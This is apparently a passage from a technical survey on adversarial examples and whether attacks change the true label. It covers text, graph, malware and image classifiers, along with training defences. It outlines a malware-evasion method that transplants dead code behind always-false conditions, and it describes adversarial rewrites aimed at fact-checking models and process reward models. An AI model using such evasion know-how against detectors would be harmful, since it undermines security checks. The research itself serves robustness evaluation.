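| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% |
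| None (originals) | | 88.8% |

The first five attacks scored significantly below the originals. They include all three attacks that use a masked language model, which makes sense because these attacks choose words that fit the gap. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of attacked texts in a different class. Readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only part of this. If readers make as many mistakes on attacked texts as on originals, a true reversal in about 22% of texts would explain the increase in disagreement. Alternatively, the attacks may have left about 44% of texts without any clear sentiment, and readers guessed. The form offered only "positive" and "negative", so the answers don't distinguish between these explanations. Loss of meaning probably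 played a part, since readers rated the clarity of attacked texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for originals.

The study included texts with up to 40% of their words replaced, but the number of replaced words did not predict whether readers still gave the correct label. A limit on the number of replaced words is the closest equivalent to ε for text. On this evidence, a stricter limit would not have made the labels more likely to stay correct. The study covered only short English reviews.

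To build AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of a popular set of English language tests, Wang and colleagues had five trained annotators label each automatically attacked text. They kept a text only if at least four annotators chose its original label.

The whole selection process discarded around 90% of the candidates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attacks that changed the meaning or misled annotators, but their breakdown for word-level attacks shows that most candidates were discarded before any annotator saw them.

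| Task | Removed by software | Removed: fewer than four agreed | Removed: label changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

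The software removed a text if it failed to fool two further models or if the attack had changed more than 15% of its words. Failing to fool another model has nothing to do with the correct label. Of the texts that annotators read, between 29% and 47% passed, depending on the task. That is still poor for attacks that are supposed to preserve the label, but it is well above 10%.

In every task, disagreement among annotators removed more texts than a clear change of label did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, annotators' agreement on sentiment was 0.74 for clean sentences and 0.26 for attacked ones. When annotators can't agree, there is no label to score the model against. Typos did much less harm than word substitutions. For sentiment, annotators kept about 78% of the texts they read from an attack that misspells words and about 35% from one that replaces words using a dictionary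 of meanings.

The four-out-of-five rule is weaker for two-label tasks. If all five annotators guess at random, they pass 19% of texts in a two-label task and under 5% in a three-label task. Wang and colleagues also exempted some attacks from the check, either because they considered these valid by definition or because people had already checked them. One exempted attack appends "and true is true" to a sentence.

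In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in film reviews until a classifier changed its answer, while keeping the meaning intact. The workers saw the classifier's confidence after every change and succeeded on about 49% of 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the results. Only 58% of the workers' successful attacks had kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% of the successful attacks by four algorithms on the same reviews.

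When the workers failed to fool the classifier, 90% of the edited reviews kept their original sentiment. The gap between 58% and 90% suggests a selection effect. The classifier was right on about 94% of ordinary reviews, so one reliable way to change its answer was to change the review's meaning. Searching for edits that change an accurate model's answer will therefore tend to turn up edits that also change the true label.

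The algorithms look safer here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successful attacks, compared with 55.4% correct answers in that study. Averaging several ratings per text, as Mozes and colleagues did, removes some individual mistakes. Text length also matters. In one review, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", making the sentence call the film one of the neatest ever made. Raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. A substitution that is harmless in a long review can reverse the sentiment of a one-sentence review, so testers need to check labels on texts as long as those the model will be used on.

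### Two audits from 2026

Recent attacks use language models to rewrite whole sentences, which makes a word count even less informative. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite factual claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to authority and vague wording. The correct label is whether the claim is true, so a rewrite may change the tone completely as long as it makes the same factual claim.

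They had a trained annotator judge 690 rewritten claims, 30 per technique, against the evidence. The annotator didn't see the original claims and could answer "true", "false" or "not enough information". They decided against a similarity filter because it would reject good attacks. For example, one false claim became "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!", which was just as false as the original but scored only 0.45 for similarity.

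Leite and colleagues instructed the language model not to change any facts, but exaggeration and minimisation preserved the label in only 37% of claims. They dropped the eight techniques that preserved it in 80% of claims or fewer. The remaining 15 techniques preserved the label in 90.22% of their 450 claims. Of the rest, seven flipped between true and false, and 37 became impossible to verify.

The cut-off is rough because each technique was tested on only 30 claims. A technique needed at least 25 preserved labels to be kept, but 25 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The 90.22% is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the same claims that were used to choose the techniques. A fresh sample would give a less biased figure.

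The audit supports some attack results better than others. When the attacker picks a technique at random, one fact-checking model's accuracy on short claims falls from 94.3% to 76.4%, even with the right evidence supplied. If the original label no longer fits about 10% of the rewrites, those rewrites can explain at most about 10 of the 18 points lost, so the model still has a real weakness.

When the attacker instead picks the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim, accuracy falls to 16.4%. A 10% failure rate matters much more here. If rewrites failed to keep the original label independently, 79% of claims would have at least one invalid version among the 15, and an attacker looking for the worst score would tend to choose it. To support the 16.4% figure, annotators would have to check the rewrites the attacker chose.

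The other audit concerns process reward models, which score each reasoning step in a written solution. Developers use these scores to train other language models. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores stay the same when a solution changes in ways that shouldn't affect its correctness. Three graduate researchers checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of change or the model's scores, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

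| Change to the solution | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Added restatements of earlier steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Added phrases such as "clearly" | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The two columns correspond to two oracles. The benchmark's automatic label depends only on the final answer, but a process reward model is supposed to grade the steps. Suppose a solution first derives x = 4 and then concludes that 2x = 8. If the steps are swapped, the answer is still 8, but the solution uses the value of x before deriving it. A process reward model would be correct to lower its score, yet the test treats any change of score as unjustified.

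Shihab and colleagues count a solution as invalid if the reasoning broke, which gives rates of 3.6%, 11.3% and 1.1%. They removed the solutions that failed, but people had read only 500 of several thousand, so the unread ones may still include broken reorderings at a similar rate. This affects one of their main findings, that reordering reduced the correlation between one model's scores and correctness by 0.152, from 0.381. Part of that loss may come from solutions that deserved a lower score.

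### Edits that change the label on purpose

All these checks test for label changes that the attacker did not intend. Researchers can also edit inputs deliberately to change the true label, as with the invariance-based images of digits. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts on a dataset to make small, meaningful edits to its test items that usually change the correct label. For example, "The ending is worth the wait" might become "The ending is hardly worth the wait". An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

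A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every version correctly. When each set is a pair of texts with different labels, a model that ignores the edit gets one text in each pair right, so it has 50% accuracy on the texts but passes no sets. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models did substantially worse on the edited items than on the original tests.

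In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making only necessary changes. The researchers then added the revised reviews, with their new labels, to the training data.

When an edit is meant to change the label, a tester also has to confirm that readers give the edited text the new label, because an incomplete edit may leave the old label in place or make the label unclear.

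Contrast sets can also show whether an attack budget allows changes to the true label. Suppose an attacker may replace one word, and editors can reverse the label of 60 out of 100 random test texts with one replacement. Label invariance then fails on at least 60 of those texts, whatever the attack, which is a lower bound like the one from the hand-drawn digits. This bound holds only if the edits fit the attacker's budget, and edits in published contrast sets often change more than one word.

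### Graphs with a computable label

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, such as papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network classifies each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker adds or removes edges, and the robustness test assumes that the node's class stays the same. Nobody can check this by looking, because a node's class isn't visible in a list of several hundred citations.

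Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, solved this by generating graphs from a known process, the contextual stochastic block model. It works as follows:

1. Each node joins class A or class B with equal probability.
2. Each node draws its features from a normal distribution centred on the average for its class.
3. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability p if they share a class and with a smaller probability q if they don't.

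Because the process is known, one can calculate the most probable class of a new node after any change to its edges. Let F be the odds in favour of A from the node's features alone, and let a and b be the numbers of its neighbours in each class. If the classes of the other nodes are known, the two classes are equally large and edges are rare, the odds that the new node belongs to A are approximately

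F × (p/q)^(a − b).

The Bayes classifier serves as the label oracle and predicts A if the odds of A exceed 1. Suppose p is four times q, the features favour A by 2 to 1, and the node has three neighbours, all in A. The odds are then 2 × 4³, or 128 to 1. Each new edge to a B node divides the odds by 4, so three edges reduce them to 2 to 1, and a fourth makes them 1 to 2, which changes the correct label to B.

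An attacker's budget often depends on how many neighbours a node has, and some tests set it at that number plus two. If all of a node's neighbours are in A, the attacker can then add enough B neighbours to outnumber them by two. In this example, the correct label stays A only if the features favour A by more than 16 to 1. Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes, the correct label has changed in a large share of the graphs that common budgets allow.

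They also measured over-robustness. In outline, they compare how many edge changes the network withstands with how many the correct label withstands. If f is the first number for a given node and g the second, the over-robust share is

1 − (average of the smaller of f and g) / (average of f).

The averages cover all tested nodes. In the example, g is 3. A network that keeps predicting A for seven added edges has an over-robust share of 1 − 3/7, or 57%. One that changes its prediction at the second edge has no over-robustness but withstands only one of the three added edges it should. An ordinary stability test would rank the first network above the Bayes classifier, which changes its prediction at exactly the right point.

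Every graph neural network that Gosch and colleagues tested showed over-robustness. One reason is that the formula for the correct label uses the neighbours' classes and ignores their features, whereas an ordinary graph neural network uses the neighbours' features at prediction time and has no access to their labels. An attacker can connect the node to B nodes whose features resemble those of A nodes. This changes the correct label but is unlikely to change the network's prediction.

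The developer can therefore use the known labels of the training nodes when classifying a new one. A simple method is label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges so that each node receives evidence from its labelled neighbours. Gosch and colleagues found that adding this information at prediction time significantly reduced over-robustness. It also improved accuracy and robustness to changes that keep the label, so there was no trade-off between the two kinds of error. They also prove that, under their definition of robustness, robustness and accuracy do not conflict when classifying a newly added node.

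The method's accuracy depends on how well the model fits the data. The oracle is exact for artificial graphs, but real citation networks have no known p and q, and authors cite papers for reasons that two probabilities can't describe. Gosch and colleagues also studied real graphs, where the evidence for a changed label is necessarily less direct. The formula is still useful to developers because it shows that a node with few neighbours and uninformative features can change class after very few edits.

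### Programs that keep their function

Attackers can change a program in ways that preserve its label by construction. Malware detectors, however, usually convert a file into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls, and an attack that edits this list directly may produce one that no working program could have. If the attack removes the feature for internet access, for instance, the new list might describe an app that can no longer send stolen data. The number of changed features therefore doesn't show whether the list still describes malware, or even a working program.

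In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) require the attacker to alter the program itself. The attacker must also state which transformations are available, preserve the program's behaviour, leave the result plausible to someone who inspects it, and ensure simple preprocessing can't undo the change.

Their own attack takes pieces of code from harmless Android apps and transplants them into malicious ones. Each piece is set to run only if a condition is true, and the attacker writes the condition so that it is always false when the app runs but hard to recognise as false from the code alone. The transplanted code never runs, so the app does what it did before, but the detector still counts every feature the code brings with it. Using a collection of about 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a leading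 detector and a hardened version of it. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

Attackers choose changes that are guaranteed to preserve a program's behavior because checking afterwards is much harder. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically. But if a change only adds code, proving that the added code cannot run is enough to show that the behavior is unchanged.

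The guarantee depends on the tool making the change as intended, and a faulty transplant can make an app crash on opening. Testers should install and run a sample of altered files and confirm that the malicious behaviour still occurs, because an app can open successfully even if that behaviour has been lost.

An attack that preserves a program's behaviour is only guaranteed to preserve its label if the label depends solely on behaviour. Malware datasets often take their labels from the votes of antivirus products, and those votes may change when the file does, even if its behaviour stays the same. Preserving behaviour also doesn't correct a label that was already wrong. If a harmless app is labelled malicious in the dataset, it will still be harmless after the attack, and a detector that correctly classifies it as harmless will be marked wrong.

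For other questions about code, preserving a program's function may not preserve the label. Renaming every variable leaves a program's output unchanged but can make the code unreadable, so the label "easy to maintain" would no longer hold. A faster version of an encryption routine may return the same results while its running time reveals the secret key. A developer needs to check whether the label depends only on the behaviour that the transformation preserves.

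### Oracles and checks by type of input

| Domain | Oracle | Check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | Panel of readers | Readers label attacked and original texts, with a "neither" option | A near-synonym reverses the opinion, or the text stops making sense |
| Relation between two sentences | Panel of readers | Several annotators must agree on the original label | Annotators no longer agree on any label |
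| Factual claim | Annotator with the evidence | Annotator judges the rewritten claim without seeing the original | The claim becomes too vague to verify |
| Written reasoning | Correct answer, plus experts for the steps | Experts check the answer and the steps separately | A step relies on a result that comes later |
| Artificial graph | Bayes classifier of the known process | Calculate the most probable class after each change | New edges outweigh the original neighbours |
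| Malware | Behaviour when the file runs | Prove that added code cannot run, then run a sample of files | The file breaks, or the recorded label never depended on behaviour |

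## Training a defence when the label may change

Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original, so it still rewards the answer "frog" when an attack has made a frog look partly like a deer. It can therefore introduce label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, even if the original dataset had none.

### How copied labels become label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the correct label as a set of probabilities. A slightly ambiguous photograph might be a cat with probability 95% and a dog with probability 5%. They measure how far an attack shifts these probabilities using the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of labels. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either class.

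Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a clean dataset, the recorded labels follow the true label probabilities of the original images.
2. An attack turns x into x′, which has different true probabilities.
3. Training copies the recorded label to x′, so the labels attached to altered images still follow the old probabilities.
4. The share of wrong labels is then at least the average total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

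Suppose 1,000 similar photographs certainly show cats, and an attack alters them so that the true label of each is "cat" with probability 90% and "dog" with probability 10%. The distance between the original and altered label distributions is 0.1. About 100 of the altered images should now be labelled "dog", but training keeps the label "cat" for all of them, so about 10% of the labels are wrong.

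Label noise can also arise where label invariance holds. If the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 55%, "cat" is still the most probable label, but the distance is 0.4 and at least 40% of the copied labels are wrong in this sense. With unlimited data, this noise would make a network overconfident without changing its answer. If the attack lowers the probability of "cat" below 50%, the network learns the wrong answer from the copied labels.

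Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the amount of noise from the attack budget ε and from q, the average probability of the recorded labels on clean images. The main term is proportional to ε(1 − q), so it grows with larger budgets and more ambiguous images. The bound subtracts a second term that grows with ε², so it is informative only for small budgets. It is also uninformative when q = 1, although the first example shows that noise can still occur in that case.

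### Why robustness can fall late in training

During adversarial training, accuracy under attack on test images often rises to a peak and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run by Dong and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell from 47.35% at the peak to 41.42% at the end, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. They attribute the fall to label noise, which makes a trained model depend more on the chance details of its training set.

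To test this, they attacked 5,000 training images once, kept the results fixed, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. At a budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, but networks trained on the clean images or on images with random noise of up to 80/255 did not. In other runs, the late fall depended on the attack budget and on how ambiguous the training images were, as the theory predicts.

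Further support came when a large network's error under attack started to fall again after about 1,000 passes through the data. Researchers had previously seen this second fall in ordinary training, often on datasets with many wrong labels.

This evidence is indirect because it doesn't include human labels for the altered images. The comparison with random noise also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Unlike random noise, attacks add patterns that networks associate with particular classes, and the network may have overfitted to those patterns for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

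### Correcting the labels with a first network

Dong and colleagues replace the copied labels with probabilities from another network:

1. Train a first network adversarially, with copied labels.
2. Soften its probabilities by dividing its class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities.
3. Mix the result with the original label, giving the softened probabilities a weight of λ and the original label a weight of 1 − λ.
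4. Choose the T and λ that best predict the labels of attacked validation images.
5. Train a second network adversarially, using these mixed probabilities as its labels.

On CIFAR-10, this procedure gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network gives an altered image a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", its probability for "cat" is 88%. Softening reduces this to 80%, and mixing in the original label "cat" raises it to 84%. The second network then learns from a label of 84% cat and 16% dog.

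The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Copied labels, peak | Copied labels, end | Corrected labels, peak | Corrected labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The late fall almost disappears. But a developer who already stops training at the peak gains only one to two percentage points, and has to do a second adversarial training run to get them.

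The corrected labels also depend on a network trained with labels copied from the clean images. If this first network is over-robust on an image, it passes the outdated label on to the second. Choosing T and λ has a similar weakness, because it requires correct labels for the attacked validation images, and copying those from the clean images reintroduces the noise. The scores in the table use the original labels, so they measure stability and don't show whether the second network is more often right about images whose label has changed.

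### A separate radius for each input

Label noise also falls if the attack stops before the correct label starts to change. The distance at which the label starts to change varies between inputs, so a single radius may be too large for some and needlessly small for others.

Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four points. The two on the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), belong to different classes, as do the two on the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). The left pair is only 0.2 apart, so no common radius can exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies that radius everywhere, but it passes within 0.1 of the lower right point even though the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. If each point's radius is instead half the distance to the nearest point of the other class, the right-hand points get 0.55 each, and the boundary has to rise to 1.45 there.

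Their training method draws several random points from the ball around each example, gives them the example's label, and trains on them. They prove that when the ball's radius is half the distance to the nearest differently labelled example (c = ½), a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy as data grows, provided the input fully determines the label. For other learning methods, they only conjecture that the training preserves accuracy. The number of examples in the proof grows faster than 3ᵈ for inputs with d dimensions, so the result has little bearing on images with thousands of colour values. Training on random points is also less effective than training on attacks, because random changes are seldom in the few directions that most affect a network.

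For photographs, this way of choosing the radius can make the problem worse. Given the measured gap between classes on CIFAR-10, setting c = ½ gives every image a radius of at least 27/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found that some images no longer fitted their labels at 8/255. A developer would have to set c to about 0.15 to bring even the smallest radius down to 8/255, and images further from other classes would still get larger radii.

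Practical methods usually adjust the strength of the attack to the network instead. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compares two of them. Friendly Adversarial Training stops attacking an image once the network has misclassified it a set number of times, and this number increases during training. Adversarial Training with Early Stopping ends the attack when the network scores a wrong class above the right one by a set margin, which also grows during training.

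On CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 16/255, Friendly Adversarial Training reached 75.27% ordinary accuracy, compared with 64.93% for standard adversarial training. It was also slightly more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 (47.34% compared with 46.21%), but less accurate under a strong gradient attack at the full 16/255 (22.93% compared with 26.73%).

Both methods stop when the network changes its answer, which doesn't show whether the correct label has changed. An over-robust network can keep its answer long after people would change theirs, so the attack continues past the point where it should have stopped.

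An image's contrast may be a better guide to how large its training radius should be. In examples that Addepalli and colleagues inspected, attacks changed what low-contrast images showed, while attacks of the same size left high-contrast images recognisable. They used contrast only to choose test images, so its value for training is untested.

### Labels that change with the image

Addepalli and colleagues want robustness at budgets where some attacks, but not all, change the correct label. They divide the altered images in the ball S(x) into an oracle-invariant set, where O(x′) = O(x), and an oracle-sensitive set, where O(x′) ≠ O(x). An ideal model would keep its answer on the first set and give the new correct label on the second. They set no requirement for images that have no clear label.

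People can't label images while a network trains, so Addepalli and colleagues use attacks that they expect either to change the label a person would give (oracle-sensitive) or to leave it unchanged (oracle-invariant). They treat images from large attacks on a robust network as oracle-sensitive, because these attacks tend to add features of another class. To get oracle-invariant images, they penalise the attack for increasing LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing activations inside a network. The usual network for LPIPS couldn't separate the two kinds of attack, so they use an averaged copy of the network they are training.

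Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, works as follows for a maximum budget of 16/255:

1. Keep the attack budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily to 16/255.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, train the network to make the same prediction on the altered image as on the original.
3. After that, alternate between two kinds of training step. In the first kind, attack the image at a reference budget of 16/255 or more, then clip the change to the current budget. The target for the clipped image is a mixture of the network's predictions on the original (weight α) and on the unclipped image (weight 1 − α).
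4. In the second kind, attack the image with the LPIPS penalty and use the prediction on the original as the target.

Suppose the network gives the original image a 90% probability of being a frog and the strongly altered image 30%. With α = 0.8, the target for the clipped image is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% frog. This target lets the network's confidence fall as the frog fades, but keeps most of the probability on the original label.

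Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with AWP, the leading earlier method that used no extra training data. The last column shows results against two attacks that don't use gradients, which they judged to leave the correct label unchanged.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
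| CIFAR-10, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP with improvements | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% |
| CIFAR-100, oracle-aligned | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% |

The method adds almost no training time. On a smaller network, training took 7 hours 16 minutes, compared with 7 hours 27 minutes for AWP.

It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from handling changed labels. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, removing both the mixed targets and the LPIPS penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.24% to 77.16%. But it raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack with a budget of 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%, compared with 19.66% for AWP. So other parts of the training method, such as the gradual increase in budget, must account for the lead over AWP at that budget.

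The simpler network's extra 2.2 points might come from images on which it still predicted the original label after the attack had changed the true one, in which case losing those points is an improvement. But removing both components also raised accuracy slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%, under one of the gradient-free attacks that should leave labels unchanged. The label-aware steps most clearly improve ordinary accuracy, with a smaller gain at 8/255.

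The method uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle throughout. If the network still predicts "frog" for an image that everyone sees as a deer, the mixed target is also "frog", and nothing in training corrects it. Addepalli and colleagues also assume that changes of 8/255 never alter a CIFAR-10 label, but when Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled images from attacks on a much stronger network, they found that some did.

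### A perturbation set that avoids other classes

A norm treats a change towards another class like any other change of the same size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes a measure called Projected Displacement, which depends on the direction of the change as well. A direction u of length 1 is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x along u to the point where the class of x first ends. The threat of a change δ is then

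threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ along u. The threat is therefore the largest fraction of the distance to another class that δ covers in any unsafe direction.

The paper proves that a change with a threat of at most 1 cannot alter the correct label. Any change that alters the label points in an unsafe direction and reaches past the end of the class, so its threat in that direction alone exceeds 1. A perfect classifier is therefore also perfectly stable under changes with a threat of at most 1, and training for stability under those changes doesn't conflict with accuracy.

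The converse fails. Place x at the origin of a large plane, and let the correct label change at a vertical line 2 units to the right. Every direction with a rightward component is unsafe. One that rises at an angle θ meets the line after 2/cos θ units. Taking the worst angle gives a change (a, b) a threat of

(a + √(a² + b²)) / 4.

A shift of (1, 0), halfway to the line, has a threat of 0.5. The shift (0, 5) runs parallel to the line and can never change the label, but its threat is 1.25. That value comes from the worst direction, 45° upwards, where the shift has a component of 3.54 units and the line is 2.83 units away. Keeping the threat below 1 therefore guarantees that the label stays the same here, but it also excludes some harmless changes.

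The set is still much larger than a ball. No ball around x with a radius above 2 is safe, but a shift of (−100, 0), directly away from the line, has a threat of 0, so a developer could train for stability against it without risking a wrong label.

The exact formula requires the oracle's class boundaries, so the paper approximates it with training images. The unsafe directions point from x to 50 representative images of each of the other classes, which makes 49,950 directions for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The approximation replaces g with half the distance from x to each of those images.

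The approximation loses the guarantee. If the only known example of the other class in the plane lies at (10, 0), the approximation places the class boundary 5 units to the right of x. A shift of (3, 0) then has a threat of only 0.6, although it crosses the line at 2.

The ImageNet tests applied 150 corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression at five levels of severity, to 5,000 images and counted every corruption as safe. The unsafe changes turned one image into another of a different class. Many corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ distance as the unsafe changes, so no ℓ∞ limit separated the two groups. A Projected Displacement limit of 1 excluded the unsafe changes and admitted most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a measure tuned on people's judgements of similarity, also separated the groups, but it requires a large pretrained network.

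Replacing a whole photograph is an easy case, because the measure is built from such differences between images. The test doesn't show that the measure would flag a subtle edit, such as a faint stroke that turns one digit into another. The measure also assigned high threats to some severe weather and contrast corruptions, perhaps correctly, since they remove most of the picture.

The paper then tested existing robust models on ImageNet with attacks limited to 16/255 in both ℓ∞ distance and threat. The best model's accuracy was 32%, compared with 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone, and another model's rose from 4% to 17%. Some increase was inevitable because the second limit leaves the attacker fewer options. An attack designed for both limits would probably lower the scores, since the paper used ordinary ℓ∞ attacks and adjusted the resulting images afterwards to meet both limits.

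These tests use models trained for other budgets, and the paper leaves training with Projected Displacement to others. The method's perturbation sets are convex, so a training program can scale down a change that exceeds the limit until it is back inside the set. The paper also describes a version that ignores changes to an image's background, and another that gives more weight to confusions between similar classes.

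### Harmless changes and human-labelled images

Developers often know of some changes that don't affect the label, such as shifting a digit by two pixels or inserting unreachable code into a program. Data augmentation applies these changes to training examples and keeps the labels. This creates little label noise if the developer is right, but a change may preserve the label only within limits. For example, a 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation but becomes a 9 after half a turn.

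Augmentation also addresses only one kind of error, because it teaches a model which changes to ignore but gives it no examples of changes it should notice. This may be why it helped only partly in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

Rauter and colleagues therefore trained on examples of both kinds, using their 500 human-labelled invariance-based digits. They tried both adding these images after ordinary adversarial training and mixing them into it. The first two rows of the table show the networks they started from.

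| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Stability accuracy | Agreement with people on invariance-based images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds of adversarial example in sequence lost much of the stability the network had already gained. Training on both together gave a better balance but beat neither specialised network at its own task. Which network is best depends on the mixture of attacks it will face. If half are invariance-based, the jointly trained network averages 75.0% and the adversarially trained one 73.4%. Joint training has the highest average when the invariance-based share is between 43% and 90%.

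Human labels were essential. Rauter and colleagues also trained on labels assigned by the generating algorithm, which they describe as the label of the starting image. With those labels, the standard network's ordinary accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

Having ten people label 500 images takes 5,000 judgements, but the developer can reuse the labels for other models because the images don't depend on the network. Mixed training also generates new ordinary adversarial images at every step and gives them copied labels, so the noise from copied labels remains.

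The results come from one small network on one simple dataset, and they fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, joint training reached 87% stability accuracy and 76% agreement with people, much better than its final scores. A developer who wants to stop training early should choose the stopping point using separate validation images, because choosing it on the test images would exaggerate the result.

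### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid errors by abstaining when the data do not determine the correct label. The robustly-reliable learner of Balcan and colleagues returns an answer with a radius η, and guarantees that the answer is correct if the attacker has moved the input by less than η. It abstains when it can't guarantee anything. This is a stronger guarantee than a robustness certificate, which only shows that the prediction stays the same and so can be given even to a classifier that gives every input the same label.

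Balcan and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to a chosen family of classifiers. The learner keeps the classifiers in this family that label all the training data correctly. The true rule is one of them, so wherever they all agree, their label is correct.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the loss. Under the true-label and constrained-adversary losses, an answer is correct if it matches the true label of the perturbed input. When the classifiers agree on an answer, the learner can guarantee that it is correct, however far the attacker moved the input.

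Under the stability loss, the answer must match the label of the original input, which the learner never sees. The original could lie anywhere within η of the received input, so the classifiers must all give the same label throughout that ball. Under the incentive-aware loss, people who deserve label 1 never alter their inputs. An input that now has label 0 must therefore have had label 0 originally, so the classifiers need to agree only at that point. An input that now has label 1 must meet the stricter stability condition.

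On the interval used earlier, the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.1. Suppose the family contains every rule with a single switch point. In the training data, the highest example with label 0 is at 0.45 and the lowest with label 1 is at 0.52. The rules that fit this data disagree only between those two values. The guarantees cover the following shares of the interval.

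| Loss | Received inputs with a guarantee | Originals that keep a guarantee under every attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-label or constrained-adversary | 93% | 73% |
| Stability | 73% | 53% |
| Incentive-aware | 83% | 73% |

The last column matters more for security because the attacker chooses which input the learner receives. Under the true-label loss, the attacker can alter 27% of the original inputs so that the learner abstains. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but may still disrupt the service.

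Balcan and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern for linear classifiers on a broad family of bell-shaped data distributions. For an attacker with budget η, and with enough data, at least about 1 − 2η of the originals keep a guarantee under the true-label loss and at least about 1 − 4η under the stability loss.

For linear classifiers, a program can calculate the radius by finding the distance to the nearest point on which two classifiers disagree even though both fit all the training data. Balcan and colleagues leave an efficient version for neural networks as an open question. The difficulty is partly inherent, because if a family is flexible enough to fit any labels, its classifiers can fit the training data and still disagree on every other point. A narrow family allows more answers, but the guarantee fails if the family doesn't contain the true rule.

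If no classifier in the family fits all the data, the learner can include every classifier with a training error below a chosen limit. A higher limit protects against more possible rules and leads to more abstentions.

### Choosing among the remedies

A developer should first have people relabel a random sample of attacked training images. If people confidently give almost all of them their original labels, standard adversarial training is adequate, and stopping when validation accuracy peaks avoids most of the drop in accuracy late in training. If people become less certain but rarely change their answer, the corrected probabilities proposed by Dong and colleagues are suitable.

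When adversarial changes alter the true label, the choice of defence depends on what the developer knows about the oracle and what the model should do with the changed inputs.

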